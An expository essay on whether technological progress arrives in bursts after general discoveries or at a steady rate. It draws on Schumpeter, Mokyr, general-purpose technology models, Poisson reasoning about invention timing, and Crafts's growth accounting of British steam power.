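# Does technological progress come in bursts set off by single general discoveries, or at a steady rate?

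## What it means for progress to come in bursts

Technological progress is growth in what people can make and do with the resources they have. Economists and historians agree that it has been enormous since about 1800, but they disagree about its timing. On one view, progress depends on a few general discoveries, meaning discoveries or inventions that people can use in many fields, and each one sets off a short burst of applications before progress slows again. On the other view, progress is the sum of many improvements, most of them small, and the total grows at a fairly steady rate.

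Two examples are often given as evidence for bursts. One is a general way of powering machines. An engineer with a working steam engine or electric motor could attach it to a pump, a loom or a vehicle without inventing a new source of power for each. The other is a class of drugs that works against many diseases. A compound that kills many kinds of bacteria can treat both pneumonia and an infected wound, and chemists can go on to make variants of it. In both cases the hard part seems to be a single discovery, after which the uses follow easily and quickly.

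The examples are persuasive partly because they combine several ideas, and writers often treat evidence for one of these ideas as evidence for the others.

### Four separate claims

The *application burst* is the claim that many applications follow one general discovery within a short time. *Clustering of discoveries* is the claim that major discoveries, even unrelated ones, bunch together in time more than chance would produce. *Skewed value* is the claim that a few discoveries account for most of the total gain. The economist Robin Hanson calls this "lumpiness", and *Lumpiness*, a wiki entry on his usage, notes that nobody has fixed how uneven things must be to qualify. *Uneven growth* is the claim that productivity growth across a whole economy speeds up and slows down as general discoveries arrive.

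In a simple story about steam, all four happen at once, but they don't have to. Suppose a country makes a general discovery exactly every ten years, each worth as much as the last. Inventors find twenty uses for each discovery within three years, and each use then takes fifty years to spread. This country has application bursts, but its discoveries come at regular intervals and are equally important, and its national productivity rises smoothly because several slow diffusions always overlap.

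If all ten of the century's major discoveries came in a single decade, but each was something like a dye, a gearbox or a vaccine, with one use and similar worth, the discoveries would cluster without setting off a burst of applications. Growth need not show a bump either, if the dye reached its buyers in five years and the gearbox took sixty. In 1940 the economist Simon Kuznets made a similar objection to the idea that innovations cause long waves in the economy. According to Silverberg's *Long Waves* (2003), he held that innovations arrive at random and spread at such different speeds that they would blur any wave.

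Skewed value alone is the easiest pattern to find in real data. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, note that later patents rarely cite most earlier ones but cite a very few heavily, and that the heavily cited ones tend to be the valuable ones. But they read the evidence as showing that performance in each field of technology improves exponentially over the long run, with no statistically reliable jumps. They suspect that the leaps earlier researchers saw came from missing data points in fields that were already improving quickly. So a few inventions can matter far more than the rest without causing a visible jump in performance. Citations are only a proxy for value, though, and a smooth curve within one field doesn't show how many uses a discovery finds in others.

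Productivity growth can also be uneven when discoveries and their applications arrive steadily. Suppose equally valuable general discoveries come forty years apart, and inventors find uses for each at a steady rate. All the uses of a discovery depend on the same supply network, however, so users adopt them together in the few years after the network is finished. Productivity then jumps every forty years.

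Important discoveries do not always make a visible difference to growth. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025), the background paper for that year's economics prize, plots income per person in Sweden and England from 1300 to 1700. The heavy plough, the windmill and the printing press all appear on the chart, but income per person barely rises.

### From discovery to productivity

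It also matters at which stage one looks for the burst. Someone makes a discovery, others find applications for it, the applications spread among users, and eventually the economy produces more from the same inputs. Godin (2013), in *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, points out that this sequence from invention to diffusion is a theory, which economists first set out in the late 1940s and early 1950s and which has received little critical attention since. The sequence may be too neat to explain why innovation happens, but it is still useful for separating the date of a discovery from the dates of its application, spread and economic effects.

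Even the date of the discovery can be unclear. Grantham (2006), in *How Economic Change Happens*, a review essay on the economic historian Abbott Payson Usher, gives several cases. A scientist suggested driving ships with a screw in 1729, and the screw propeller came to fruition in the 1840s. The first patent for a gas turbine dates from 1791, but engineers had a practical one only in the 1930s, when steels and other materials could withstand the heat. Whether applications followed "soon after" the gas turbine therefore depends on which of two dates, some 140 years apart, counts as its discovery.

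Once applications exist, they spread among users. The share of possible users who have adopted a technique, plotted against time, usually traces a stretched S that is nearly flat at first, then steep, then nearly flat again. People mostly take up a new technique after seeing somebody else use it, so the pace of uptake depends on both how many people have it and how many don't. The simplest formula for this is the logistic curve, in which the yearly gain is *k* × *s* × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of users who have adopted and *k* sets the speed. With *k* at 0.11, a technique takes about forty years to go from 10% of users to 90%. The share grows by about a tenth of a percentage point a year when 1% have adopted, and by 2.75 points a year, its maximum, at 50%. Going from 1% to 50% takes about 42 years.

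Gerald Silverberg notes that an invention has its greatest effect on growth when its diffusion is halfway through, which may be decades after the invention. He and Doris Lehnert found almost no correlation between the amount of innovation in a period and productivity growth in the same period, but innovation did predict productivity growth very well 20 to 30 years later. Such a long delay is compatible with a rush of applications, but it would make the rush very hard to see in national statistics.

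The usual measure at the last stage is total factor productivity, the output growth left after counting growth in labour and capital. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours of work by 1%, and a third of national income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers. Capital then accounts for 1 point of the growth and labour for about 0.67, which leaves about 1.33 points of total factor productivity growth. Because it is a remainder, it contains measurement errors and everything else the other two figures miss. To find out what a particular technology contributed, economists have to split growth up further, a procedure they call growth accounting.

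### What "steady" can mean

Economists who call growth steady usually mean that it continues at a constant percentage rate. According to *From stagnation to sustained growth*, income per person in many industrial countries has grown by almost 2% a year since the early 19th century, apart from episodes such as the Great Depression. At 2% a year, income doubles in about 35 years. Even so, the same paper notes that more than a tenth of American companies go out of business every year, and about as many start up. Steady growth in the whole economy is therefore weak evidence that individual industries grow steadily.

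Steady progress could also mean adding the same amount each year. A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 2 every year reaches 300 after a century, while one that grows by 2% every year reaches 724. On an ordinary graph the first is a straight line, even though its growth rate falls from 2% to about 0.7%. The second seems to surge in the final decades, even though its growth rate never changes. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same record shows steady progress because one is thinking in percentages and the other in amounts.

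Discoveries, which are counted rather than measured, could also arrive at random but at a constant average rate. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Each event is independent of the others, so an invention this year makes one next year neither more nor less likely. This is the standard model of events that don't cluster, although the events it produces look surprisingly clustered.

Take an average of 3 major inventions a decade. The chance of exactly *n* in a given decade is e⁻³ × 3ⁿ / *n*!, which gives these figures:

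| Major inventions in a decade | Chance | Expected number of such decades out of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 15% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 22% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 22% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 17% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 6 or more | 8% | 1.7 |

Over two centuries, then, chance alone should produce about one decade with no inventions and one or two with at least twice the average number. About fifteen of the sixty or so inventions would follow the previous one within a year. A historian who didn't know that chance had produced this record would very likely describe an age of stagnation and an age of invention, and might well find causes for both.

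To show real clustering, one has to find more variation than this. In a Poisson process, the variance of the counts equals their mean, so a variance clearly larger than the mean, called overdispersion, is a sign that something besides chance is bunching the events. Clustering also has to be defined before it can be tested, and *Breaking the Waves*, a statistical study of major innovations, defines it in several ways.

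Growth can be uneven even when innovations do not cluster. Silverberg and Lehnert built a model economy in which innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process) and spread as firms invest in the more profitable equipment. Output in the model still showed marked swings on a scale of 40 to 60 years, though not at regular intervals. A model cannot settle what happened in any real economy, but this result does mean that long booms and slumps, even if genuine, are poor evidence that discoveries came in clusters.

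### Swarms, accumulation and leaps

Joseph Schumpeter is the economist most closely linked with the idea that progress comes in bursts. His *The Analysis of Economic Change* (1935) distinguishes innovation from growth that an economy can absorb a little at a time, such as a rising population. An innovation is a change in how things are produced that cannot happen in tiny steps. For example, adding more mail-coaches never produces a railway. Schumpeter also distinguished innovation from invention, which he thought had no effect on business until somebody put it into practice.

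Schumpeter thought innovations bunch because the first success wears down resistance to the new thing, which makes it easier to repeat and to try something similar in another direction, as happened with the motor car. An essay from NYU Stern quotes an earlier book of his, which called the result "the swarm-like appearance of entrepreneurs". Schumpeter did not claim to have proved any of this. In the 1935 article, he asked readers to accept clustering as a postulate and invited doubters to look around them in industrial life. He also expected the effects to be slow, allowing 50 to 100 years for a country to electrify.

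Later researchers took the idea to be that major innovations of all kinds come in waves, and looked for the waves in lists of inventions. Silverberg argues that this was a different hypothesis. One radical innovation may lead to a swarm of imitators, improvements and side inventions, but that does not imply that unrelated radical innovations appear at about the same time. Schumpeter never required them to, since a single innovation could set off a long boom if it was radical enough. The 1935 article supports Silverberg on the mechanism. An early success with motor cars makes the next car easier to develop, and perhaps the lorry, but it is hard to see how it would speed up the invention of a new dye. In the terms above, Schumpeter's swarm is much closer to an application burst than to clustering of discoveries.

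Schumpeter's example of the railway and the mail-coach also illustrates the usual distinction between *radical* innovation, a new way of doing something, and *incremental* innovation, an improvement to an existing way. The distinction is hard to apply because scholars define "radical" differently, and an invention can be radical by one definition but not by others. In the literature that Park and Magee review, some scholars call an invention radical because it is important, others because it rests on new knowledge or joins unfamiliar pieces of old knowledge, and others because it greatly improves performance, for instance by a factor of five to ten. Silverberg would rather drop the dichotomy and treat innovations as varying continuously in size.

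Usher, whose *A History of Mechanical Invention* appeared in 1929, is often placed on the gradual side. This is about half right, because his account includes a small leap with years of work before and after it. Grantham explains that Usher rejected the view that inventions come from the inspiration of a few gifted people, which made each one a kind of miracle. He also rejected the view that they emerge automatically, in small steps, whenever necessity presses, which left the inventor nothing to do. Usher thought that somebody must first pose a specific problem and that the materials for solving it must be at hand. An act of insight follows, and then a long stage of "critical revision" in which people make the idea work.

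James Watt's insight was to condense the steam in a separate vessel, which Usher considered a critical revision of Thomas Newcomen's earlier engine. Watt then needed nearly a decade to make his engine commercially viable, and would probably have failed without Matthew Boulton's machinists and John Wilkinson's machine for boring accurate cylinders. Usher's method also splits steam power into separate lines of descent, with the piston engine descending from the hand pump and the steam turbine from the horizontal water wheel. Whether steam counts as one general discovery or several depends on how one groups these inventions.

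The sociologist S. C. Gilfillan put more weight on accumulation. In 1935 he published two books drawn from his doctoral dissertation, according to Ballandonne's study of his career. *The Sociology of Invention* set out the theory, and *Inventing the Ship* was the case study. The ship suits the theory because it is hard to name its inventor or the year of its invention. *The structure of invention* groups Gilfillan with Usher and the sociologist William Ogburn, who all saw invention as combining existing technologies and opposed the idea that it springs from genius.

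In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr tried to account for both sudden leaps and gradual accumulation. He distinguished macroinventions, which are radical new ideas with little precedent, from microinventions, the small steps that improve and adapt existing techniques. An Econlib piece on his work equates macroinventions with what economists now call general-purpose technologies, which are widely used, keep improving, and make invention in other fields more productive. In *Punctuated Equilibria and Technological Progress* (1990), Mokyr borrowed the term "punctuated equilibria" from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who held that species change little for long stretches and that new ones form in comparatively short episodes. In *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* (1998), he contrasted their view with the gradualism of the economist Alfred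 Marshall, and saw the same disagreement in the debate over whether the Industrial Revolution was a real break with the past.

Mokyr did not think the leaps were enough to sustain growth. In *Bottom-up or top-down*, Mokyr writes that the famous inventors of the Industrial Revolution relied on hundreds of obscure artisans and engineers, whose microinventions made the big breakthroughs work better and break down less. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, likewise reports that Mokyr attributes sustained growth to a constant stream of such small inventions. Mokyr also uses this idea to explain why incomes stayed flat before 1700. Europe had windmills and the printing press, but the improvements and new uses that people now expect to follow a great invention did not keep coming.

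## Economic models of how one invention leads to many others

Mokyr's history raises the question of why some great inventions draw a long stream of improvements and new uses, while the windmill and the printing press drew so few before 1700. In *General Purpose Technologies*, the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) gave an answer based on incentives. An invention leads to others when it makes them more profitable, and those inventions can then make improving the original more profitable. Economists have since built growth models on this idea.

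### Three marks of a general-purpose technology

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology by its wide use, its room for improvement and its boost to invention in other fields. They called the third feature "innovational complementarities", meaning that research in the industries using the technology yields more as the technology improves.

The semiconductor chip was their example from their own time. Engineers can break the workings of almost any machine into simple logical steps that a chip can carry out. In a clock, for example, a chain of identical circuits, each running at half the speed of the one before, can replace a train of gears. The chip often needs many more steps than the mechanical version, but chips became cheap enough to make the switch worthwhile. A kilobit of memory cost over four dollars in the early 1970s and less than a cent some twenty years later.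 Transistors went into hearing aids first, then radios, and later television sets and computers.

The complementarities are easiest to see in products such as the CT scanner, which has to process millions of pieces of information in a few seconds. An engineer with a good idea for scanning the body could do little with it until chips were fast enough. Without complementarities, a technology could be useful everywhere and still lead to no further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg found a similar idea in earlier work by the economist Zvi Griliches, who called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing" because breeders could use the method to develop better corn for each locality.

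### The loop between a technology and its uses

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, one industry makes the core technology, such as chips, and many others, such as computer makers, use it. Let *z* be the quality of chips, *w* their price, and *T* the level of the computer maker's own technology. The computer maker chooses *T* to maximize *π*(*w*, *z*, *T*) − *C*(*T*), where *π* is its return before research costs and *C* is the cost of the research. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that ∂²*π*/∂*z*∂*T* is positive. This complementarity means that a small improvement in computers earns more when chips are better, so computer makers do more research when *z* goes up.

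Better computers also increase the chip maker's gain from improving its chips. The chip maker earns *w* − *c* on each chip, where *c* is the cost of producing one, and demand for good chips rises as computers improve. Better or cheaper chips attract industries that previously had no use for them, such as car makers, and the larger market gives the chip maker another reason to invest.

The more strongly each side responds to the other, the larger the total gain and the longer it takes to arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a discovery improves chips by 1 unit. Each unit of improvement in chips leads computer makers to improve computers by half a unit three years later, and each unit of improvement in computers leads chip makers to improve chips by half a unit three years after that. Chips then gain 1 unit at once, 0.25 after six years, 0.06 after twelve, and about 1.33 in all, so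 three quarters of the gain comes at the start. If each side instead responds with 0.9 units, chips gain about 5.3 units in all but take 18 years to pass half of that total.

The loop also tends to produce less innovation than it could, because each side considers only its own profits. To earn anything from research, the chip maker must charge more than a chip costs to produce, but that markup reduces what computer makers earn from their own research. Neither extreme in pricing gives both sides the right incentive, since selling chips at cost would leave the chip maker no reason to improve them, and charging each buyer exactly what the chips were worth would leave buyers no reason to do research of their own. The industries that use chips also affect one another. A car maker that buys more chips helps pay for better ones, which also improve hospital scanners, but it has no reason to take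 that benefit into account.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that if a chip maker and the industries that use its chips deal with each other only through ordinary sales, both will innovate "too little, too late." They proved that the best outcome separate firms can reach has less research and fewer participating industries than the best outcome for society. The proof assumes that the chip maker's share of the total benefit does not grow as chips improve, which they thought plausible but did not test.

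How late innovation comes depends on what each side knows about the other's plans. In a version of the model where the two sides take turns, the worse each is at forecasting the other's next step, the smaller every step is and the lower the level at which progress settles. In 1992, makers of personal computers knew that Intel's next processor was due late that year and roughly how fast it would be, so they could do part of their design work before they had one. A large and demanding customer can also speed up innovation. The US Defense Department bought advanced components in the 1950s and 1960s and carried part of the risk, and IBM and the telephone company AT&T's Bell System played a similar role as private buyers. When there is such a customer, some of the speed of a burst of applications is due to the customer rather than the discovery.

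### Building first, growing later

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modelled only the core technology and its users, and inferred the effect on growth from that. Trajtenberg and the economist Elhanan Helpman then modelled a whole economy in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998). In their model, a new general-purpose technology is useless until firms have enough complementary parts. A later paper, *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth*, explains in its summary of the model that parts developed for the old technology don't fit the new one. Growth therefore runs in cycles of two phases. In the first, firms keep producing with the old technology while researchers develop parts for the new one, and output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. In the second, there are enough parts for firms to switch to the new technology, and growth speeds up.

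Output can fall after a general discovery because the people developing parts for it are not producing goods. In an economy of 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year, output falls to 90 units a year if ten of them spend ten years on parts, a total loss of 100 units. If the new technology then lets all 100 workers make 1.25 units each, output rises to 125 and the economy recovers its loss in four years. Judged on the first ten years alone, the discovery would appear to have done harm.

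Some of the fall may come from how statisticians measure output. IWB Blog's *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies* (2019) quotes the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who argue that firms need large intangible investments to realise a general-purpose technology's potential, and that these investments often go unmeasured. If the work of redesigning a business doesn't count as output, a country doing a lot of it looks less productive than it is.

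The phases also need not happen everywhere at once. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996) model industries adopting the technology one after another, with the transistor as their example. Each adoption sets off its own two-phase cycle. When every industry has adopted, they all resume research, and this "second wave" brings a spell of sustained growth. In this model, one general discovery can therefore produce several small slowdowns and recoveries, with the strongest growth at the end.

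### How long a burst lasts: an illustration

Equally general discoveries can set off bursts of different lengths, depending on how quickly inventors find the applications. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a discovery opens up 100 possible applications and that inventors find each one independently at a rate *r* per year. After *t* years they will have found about 100 × (1 − e^(−*rt*)) of them, reaching half after 0.69/*r* years. That is about 3.5 years at *r* = 0.2 and about 35 years at *r* = 0.02.

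Now suppose that each application needs a complementary invention of its own before anyone can work on it, and that these complements arrive at a rate of 0.02 a year. Once its complement exists, inventors still find each application at a rate of 0.2 a year.

| Applications found after | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find (*r* = 0.2) | 63 | 86 | 98 | 100 |
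| Hard to find (*r* = 0.02) | 10 | 18 | 33 | 55 |
| Easy to find, but each waits for its own complement | 4 | 11 | 26 | 50 |

When the applications have to wait, the number found each year starts at zero and peaks at around 1.5, about 13 years after the discovery. It then falls so slowly that inventors are still finding one a year in year 40. When applications are easy to find and need no complement, inventors find 18 in the first year.

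Many separate obstacles spread a burst out, but if all 100 applications wait for the same complement, such as a supply network, the burst is only delayed. If the complement arrives at a rate of 0.02 a year, there is an even chance that it takes more than 35 years. Once it arrives, inventors find half the applications within 3.5 years.

Applications may also become possible only gradually, as the core technology gets better and cheaper. If 2 new ones become possible each year for 50 years, inventors working at *r* = 0.2 will be finding about 1.7 a year after a decade and never more than 2, which is close to a steady flow. Room for improvement, the second of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's marks, therefore makes a short burst less likely, because a technology that has a lot of it is much worse when new than it will be later, and many of its uses have to wait until it is good enough.

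A burst is short only if inventors can find each use quickly and most of the uses are possible from the start. The complementary technologies and facilities must also exist already, unless a single missing one is holding everything back. A drug class that doctors can give with their existing syringes and hospitals comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a new way of powering factories. The main economic effects of both steam and electricity came long after the first working machines.

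Firms also differ in how hard it is for them to use the same technology. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb note that the literature emphasizes the cost of co-invention, the inventing each firm must do for itself. Wide variation in these costs would lengthen a burst even if every application were technically easy. The three economists also note that economic models give little insight into when the next big idea will arrive. This theory is therefore relevant to bursts of applications and uneven growth, but has little bearing on whether discoveries cluster.

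### Does growth have to slow down and then surge?

Many researchers have taken the two-phase pattern to be the theory's central prediction. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply that the pattern comes from the assumptions of the first models. Those models assume that only one general-purpose technology is in use at a time, so the economy rises and falls with it, and that everyone recognises the technology when it arrives and can predict its value over its whole lifetime. Bekar and colleagues think these assumptions plainly contradict history, in which several such technologies overlap and people often misjudge which inventions will matter.

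Carlaw and Lipsey built a different model in 2011. It has one sector that develops general-purpose technologies, one that finds applications for them, and one that produces goods. Several technologies can exist at once, and nobody knows in advance when the next will come or how powerful it will be. Over many runs, they found no consistent link between the arrival of a technology and a slowdown or surge in growth. Surges sometimes occurred, such as when two technologies arrived together or when one was far more powerful than usual, as they think electricity probably was. More often, the effects of technologies at different stages cancelled out. But when they stopped new technologies from arriving, the old ones eventually ran into diminishing returns and growth stopped. General discoveries can therefore be essential to growth without causing visible slowdowns or surges.

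This shows that smooth growth is possible, but not that it is usual. How much the effects cancel out depends on how many technologies overlap and how unequal they are, which has to be determined from historical evidence.

The disagreement over surges is partly about definitions. Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, two economists who compared electricity with information technology, defined a general-purpose technology as one "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact". Bekar and colleagues object that this definition makes it impossible to test whether such technologies always have a large effect on the economy. They prefer to define them by technical features. A general-purpose technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies and makes many further inventions possible, some of which transform the economy or society. It also has no close substitutes and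 a wide range of applications, and it starts out crude. Lasers meet this definition, since shops, hospitals and astronomers all use them for things that nobody could do before, but they caused no visible upheaval in the economy because they fitted into the way it already worked.

Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) criticize the requirement that there be no close substitutes. In *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, they point out that nearly every accepted example has some substitute, and that gas and electricity companies competed for the household market in the 1930s. Bekar and colleagues are thinking of uses such as computers and radios, which only electricity can power. Whether electricity passes the test therefore depends on which of its uses is considered.

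General-purpose technologies also start out crude, which makes it difficult to say when they become general. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that no exact date marks the change. Korzinov and Savin (2018), in *General Purpose Technologies as an Emergent Property*, model generality as something a technology acquires as inventors combine it with other technologies, rather than something it has from the start. If they are right, some of what looks like a burst of applications following a general discovery is the process by which the discovery becomes general.

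Bekar and colleagues also defend the theory against two studies that seem to contradict it. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found that electrical patents received fewer citations than others, and from a narrower range of industries, and concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definition of a general purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues' reply is convincing on the main point, because a patent for a television doesn't cite the invention of electric power, even though a television is useless without it. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in five countries and found no general boost to productivity. Bekar and colleagues answer that the theory never required one. This is fair, but a theory that is compatible with a slowdown, a surge or neither cannot serve as evidence that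 general discoveries make growth uneven.

### Is a single technology the right thing to study?

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that historians need the concept of a general-purpose technology. In his 2011 book *A Great Leap Forward*, which Bekar and colleagues take as representative of historians' criticism, he notes that an invention's importance is separate from its generality. The cotton gin had one purpose and arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen is useful to everyone and made little difference. He also asks whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common for a single category to be useful. Finally, he argues that theorists have got some of the history wrong. Several treated the dynamo as the breakthrough behind commercial electricity, but he says inventors had been developing it for decades and the critical step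 was the steam turbine.

Bekar and colleagues rule out the pen because it has many close substitutes. They accept the point about the dynamo, but reply that a general-purpose technology is a body of knowledge, in this case how to generate and distribute electricity, and never a single machine. They defend the usefulness of the category by comparing it to "monopoly" and "competition", which economists find helpful even though real industries vary continuously between them. That is a reason for theorists to keep the concept, but it doesn't show that the concept helps to explain any particular episode, and Bekar and colleagues concede that economic historians may not find it useful. Field's point about the cotton gin also stands, because they agree that other technologies can have similar effects. Counting general-purpose technologies will therefore not give a complete list of the discoveries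 that moved the economy.

Researchers keep adding to the list of general-purpose technologies, and its length has become a problem. The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright complained in 1999 that "History may not have been long enough" for so many separate revolutions. Nuvolari, in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, thinks even steam is hard to classify. From around 1800 engineers began to work with high-pressure steam, which required a new body of knowledge although the engines looked much the same. If high-pressure steam was a new general-purpose technology, theorists lack the rule they need for telling new technologies from improvements. If it was the same technology, steam was in use for more than a century, during which many unrelated inventions also affected growth. Either way, economists can't simply attribute a surge in productivity to the steam engine.

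Nuvolari would rather study what the Swedish economist Erik Dahmén called *development blocks*, groups of activities that complement and stimulate one another. In the British industrial revolution, the block consisted of machinery, machine tools, steam engines, coal and iron-making. In computing, it consists of semiconductors, computers, software and networks. Progress in each part of a block both depends on and supports progress in the others, as in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's loop, but there is no core technology. The parts also develop at their own pace. In Britain, the early mechanisation of industry came before the widespread use of steam, so it can't have been an application of steam.

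The two approaches are similar in that Bekar and colleagues also include a cluster of supporting technologies in their definition. They differ over what started the burst. If steam was the core, the discovery of steam power started it, and it makes sense to count the years from Newcomen or Watt. But if steam was one member of a block, there was no single starting point, and what looks like a burst is several lines of invention reaching the stage at which they can help one another. The second explanation fits the British case better but is harder to test. Nuvolari himself says that researchers have hardly begun to identify or measure the links within blocks.

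## Steam power in Britain: what growth accounting shows

Nuvolari's objection makes it hard to say when steam power began, but economists can still estimate when it raised output. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts did this for Britain from 1760 to 1910 in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), and revised his estimates in a 2004 article with the same title. He found that steam added almost nothing to national productivity before 1830. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, about 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented his engine in 1769.

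### Capital deepening and social saving

Crafts counts two ways steam could raise output per worker. Each worker could have more steam power to use, which economists call capital deepening, and steam power could become cheaper to produce. Steam's contribution to growth is *s* × *g* + *p*, where *s* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of steam engines, *g* is the yearly growth of steam horsepower per worker, and *p* is the yearly productivity gain in supplying steam power, as a share of GDP. For stationary engines, the kind in mills and mines, *s* was 2.2% and *g* was 3.9% between 1870 and 1910, so capital deepening added about 0.09% a year to output per worker.

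To estimate *p*, Crafts used *social saving*, the extra cost of producing the current quantity of something with the old technology. The economic historian Robert Fogel made this measure popular with a 1964 book on American railways. In 1870 a typical Lancashire textile mill paid £7.9 to run one horsepower of steam for a year, counting coal, labour, interest and depreciation. By 1910 it paid £4.0 (both figures are in 1900 prices). Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower by the end of the period, so at the 1870 cost its users would have paid about £37.7 million more a year (3.9 × 9.659 million). That was 1.84% of GDP, or 0.05% a year over 40 years. With capital deepening included, stationary engines contributed 0.14% a year.

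A cost saving counts as a productivity gain because, if wages, interest and the price of coal stay the same, halving the cost of a horsepower frees half the resources used to produce it for other work. As Crafts (2002) explains in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, this holds exactly only if markets are competitive throughout the economy, and the measure usually exaggerates the gain. Mill owners in 1910 would have bought less steam power at twice the price. If they had bought half as much, and demand fell in a straight line as the price rose, the true gain would be three quarters of the calculated one, or about 1.4% of GDP. This bias overstates steam's importance, so it can't explain why Crafts's numbers are so small.

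### A late peak

Stationary engines and railways together added 0.01% a year to output per worker in 1760–1800, 0.02% in 1800–30, 0.20% in 1830–50, 0.38% in 1850–70 and 0.21% in 1870–1910. The 2004 article also includes steamships, which makes the fall after 1870 much smaller.

| Percentage points added to yearly growth in output per worker | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
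| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Multiplying each rate by the number of years it lasted shows that steam raised output per worker by about 26% over the 150 years. Only about 1 percentage point of that came before 1830, and nearly half came after 1870, when Watt's engine was a century old.

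Steam's contribution was also modest at its peak, smaller than that of computers in the United States even before the mid-1990s. But it explains part of why British growth sped up. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that output per worker grew by 0.31% a year in 1800–30 and by 0.92% in 1830–60. Steam supplied about 6% of the growth before 1830 and somewhat more than a quarter of it afterwards, so it accounted for about two fifths of the acceleration. This supports the claim that growth is uneven, although the acceleration took decades and most of it had other causes.

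There is much weaker evidence that British growth faltered in the late 19th century because inventors had exhausted the main uses of steam and electricity wasn't ready to take over. Some economists have argued this, but Crafts rejects it. Steam's total contribution to growth fell by only 0.1 points after 1870, and railways account for all of the fall. Growth in industrial output per worker did drop, from 1.5% a year in 1831–71 to 0.8% in 1871–1911. But capital deepening through steam engines added 0.39 points a year to industrial growth after 1870, compared with 0.18 in the previous forty years, so industry slowed even though steam was contributing more to its growth.

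### Why steam took so long

For decades, most British mill owners had a good alternative to the steam engine. Crafts takes his figures for horsepower from the historian J. W. Kanefsky:

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Wind horsepower | Steam's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 20,000 | 47% |
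| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

Between 1760 and 1800 Britain added 50,000 horsepower of water power and only 30,000 of steam. Steam power caught up with water power in 1830, and water power kept growing for some time afterward. Even in 1870, almost half of all steam power was in mining and cotton textiles, while farming and most services hardly used it.

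Replacing a water wheel with a steam engine saves money only if the engine costs less to run, and the cost of steam power hardly changed between 1800 and 1830. A horsepower cost a Lancashire mill £20.4 a year in both years. Other prices fell, so steam may have become relatively more expensive. Crafts thinks a real decline in productivity unlikely, and assumes that the only progress came from Cornwall. By the early 1830s, engineers there were saving coal worth £84,300 a year on engines that made up 5% to 10% of the country's steam horsepower.

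The Cornish engineers were using steam at high pressure, which does more work for the same amount of coal. Thomas Newcomen's engines burned about 30 lb of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, and Watt's low-pressure engines burned 12.5 lb. High-pressure engines brought this down to 5 lb in the mid-19th century and 2 lb in the early 20th. (The 2003 paper gives these figures per year, a slip that the 2004 article corrects. Even a perfect engine could run for only two or three days at one horsepower on 12.5 lb of coal.)

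The value of this efficiency depended on the price of coal. For an engine running 3,000 hours a year, cutting coal use from 12.5 lb to 5 lb per horsepower-hour saves about 10 tons a year for each horsepower. That is worth £10 if coal costs £1 a ton, but only £2.50 if it costs five shillings, which may not pay for a stronger boiler. Cornish tin mines had very expensive coal. Lancashire mills had cheap coal and needed steadier power than the Cornish engines gave, so high pressure didn't pay there until after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Progress sped up after 1850, when physicists' theory of heat explained why high pressure worked. The yearly cost of a horsepower fell from £13.4 in 1850 to £8.0 in 1870.

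Watt's patented engine was good enough for some uses but too expensive for most others. Wider use had to wait for improvements, as in models of general-purpose technologies, and those improvements depended on boilermakers and physicists as well as engine builders.

Existing water wheels also slowed the switch to steam. Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Gaining Steam*, studied 80,000 census records of American flour and lumber mills from 1850 to 1880 and found that new mills were four times as likely to use steam as established water mills. An owner who had already paid for a dam and a wheel could not sell them. The researchers estimate that switching cost a mill about two months of revenue, nearly all of it money already sunk in water power.

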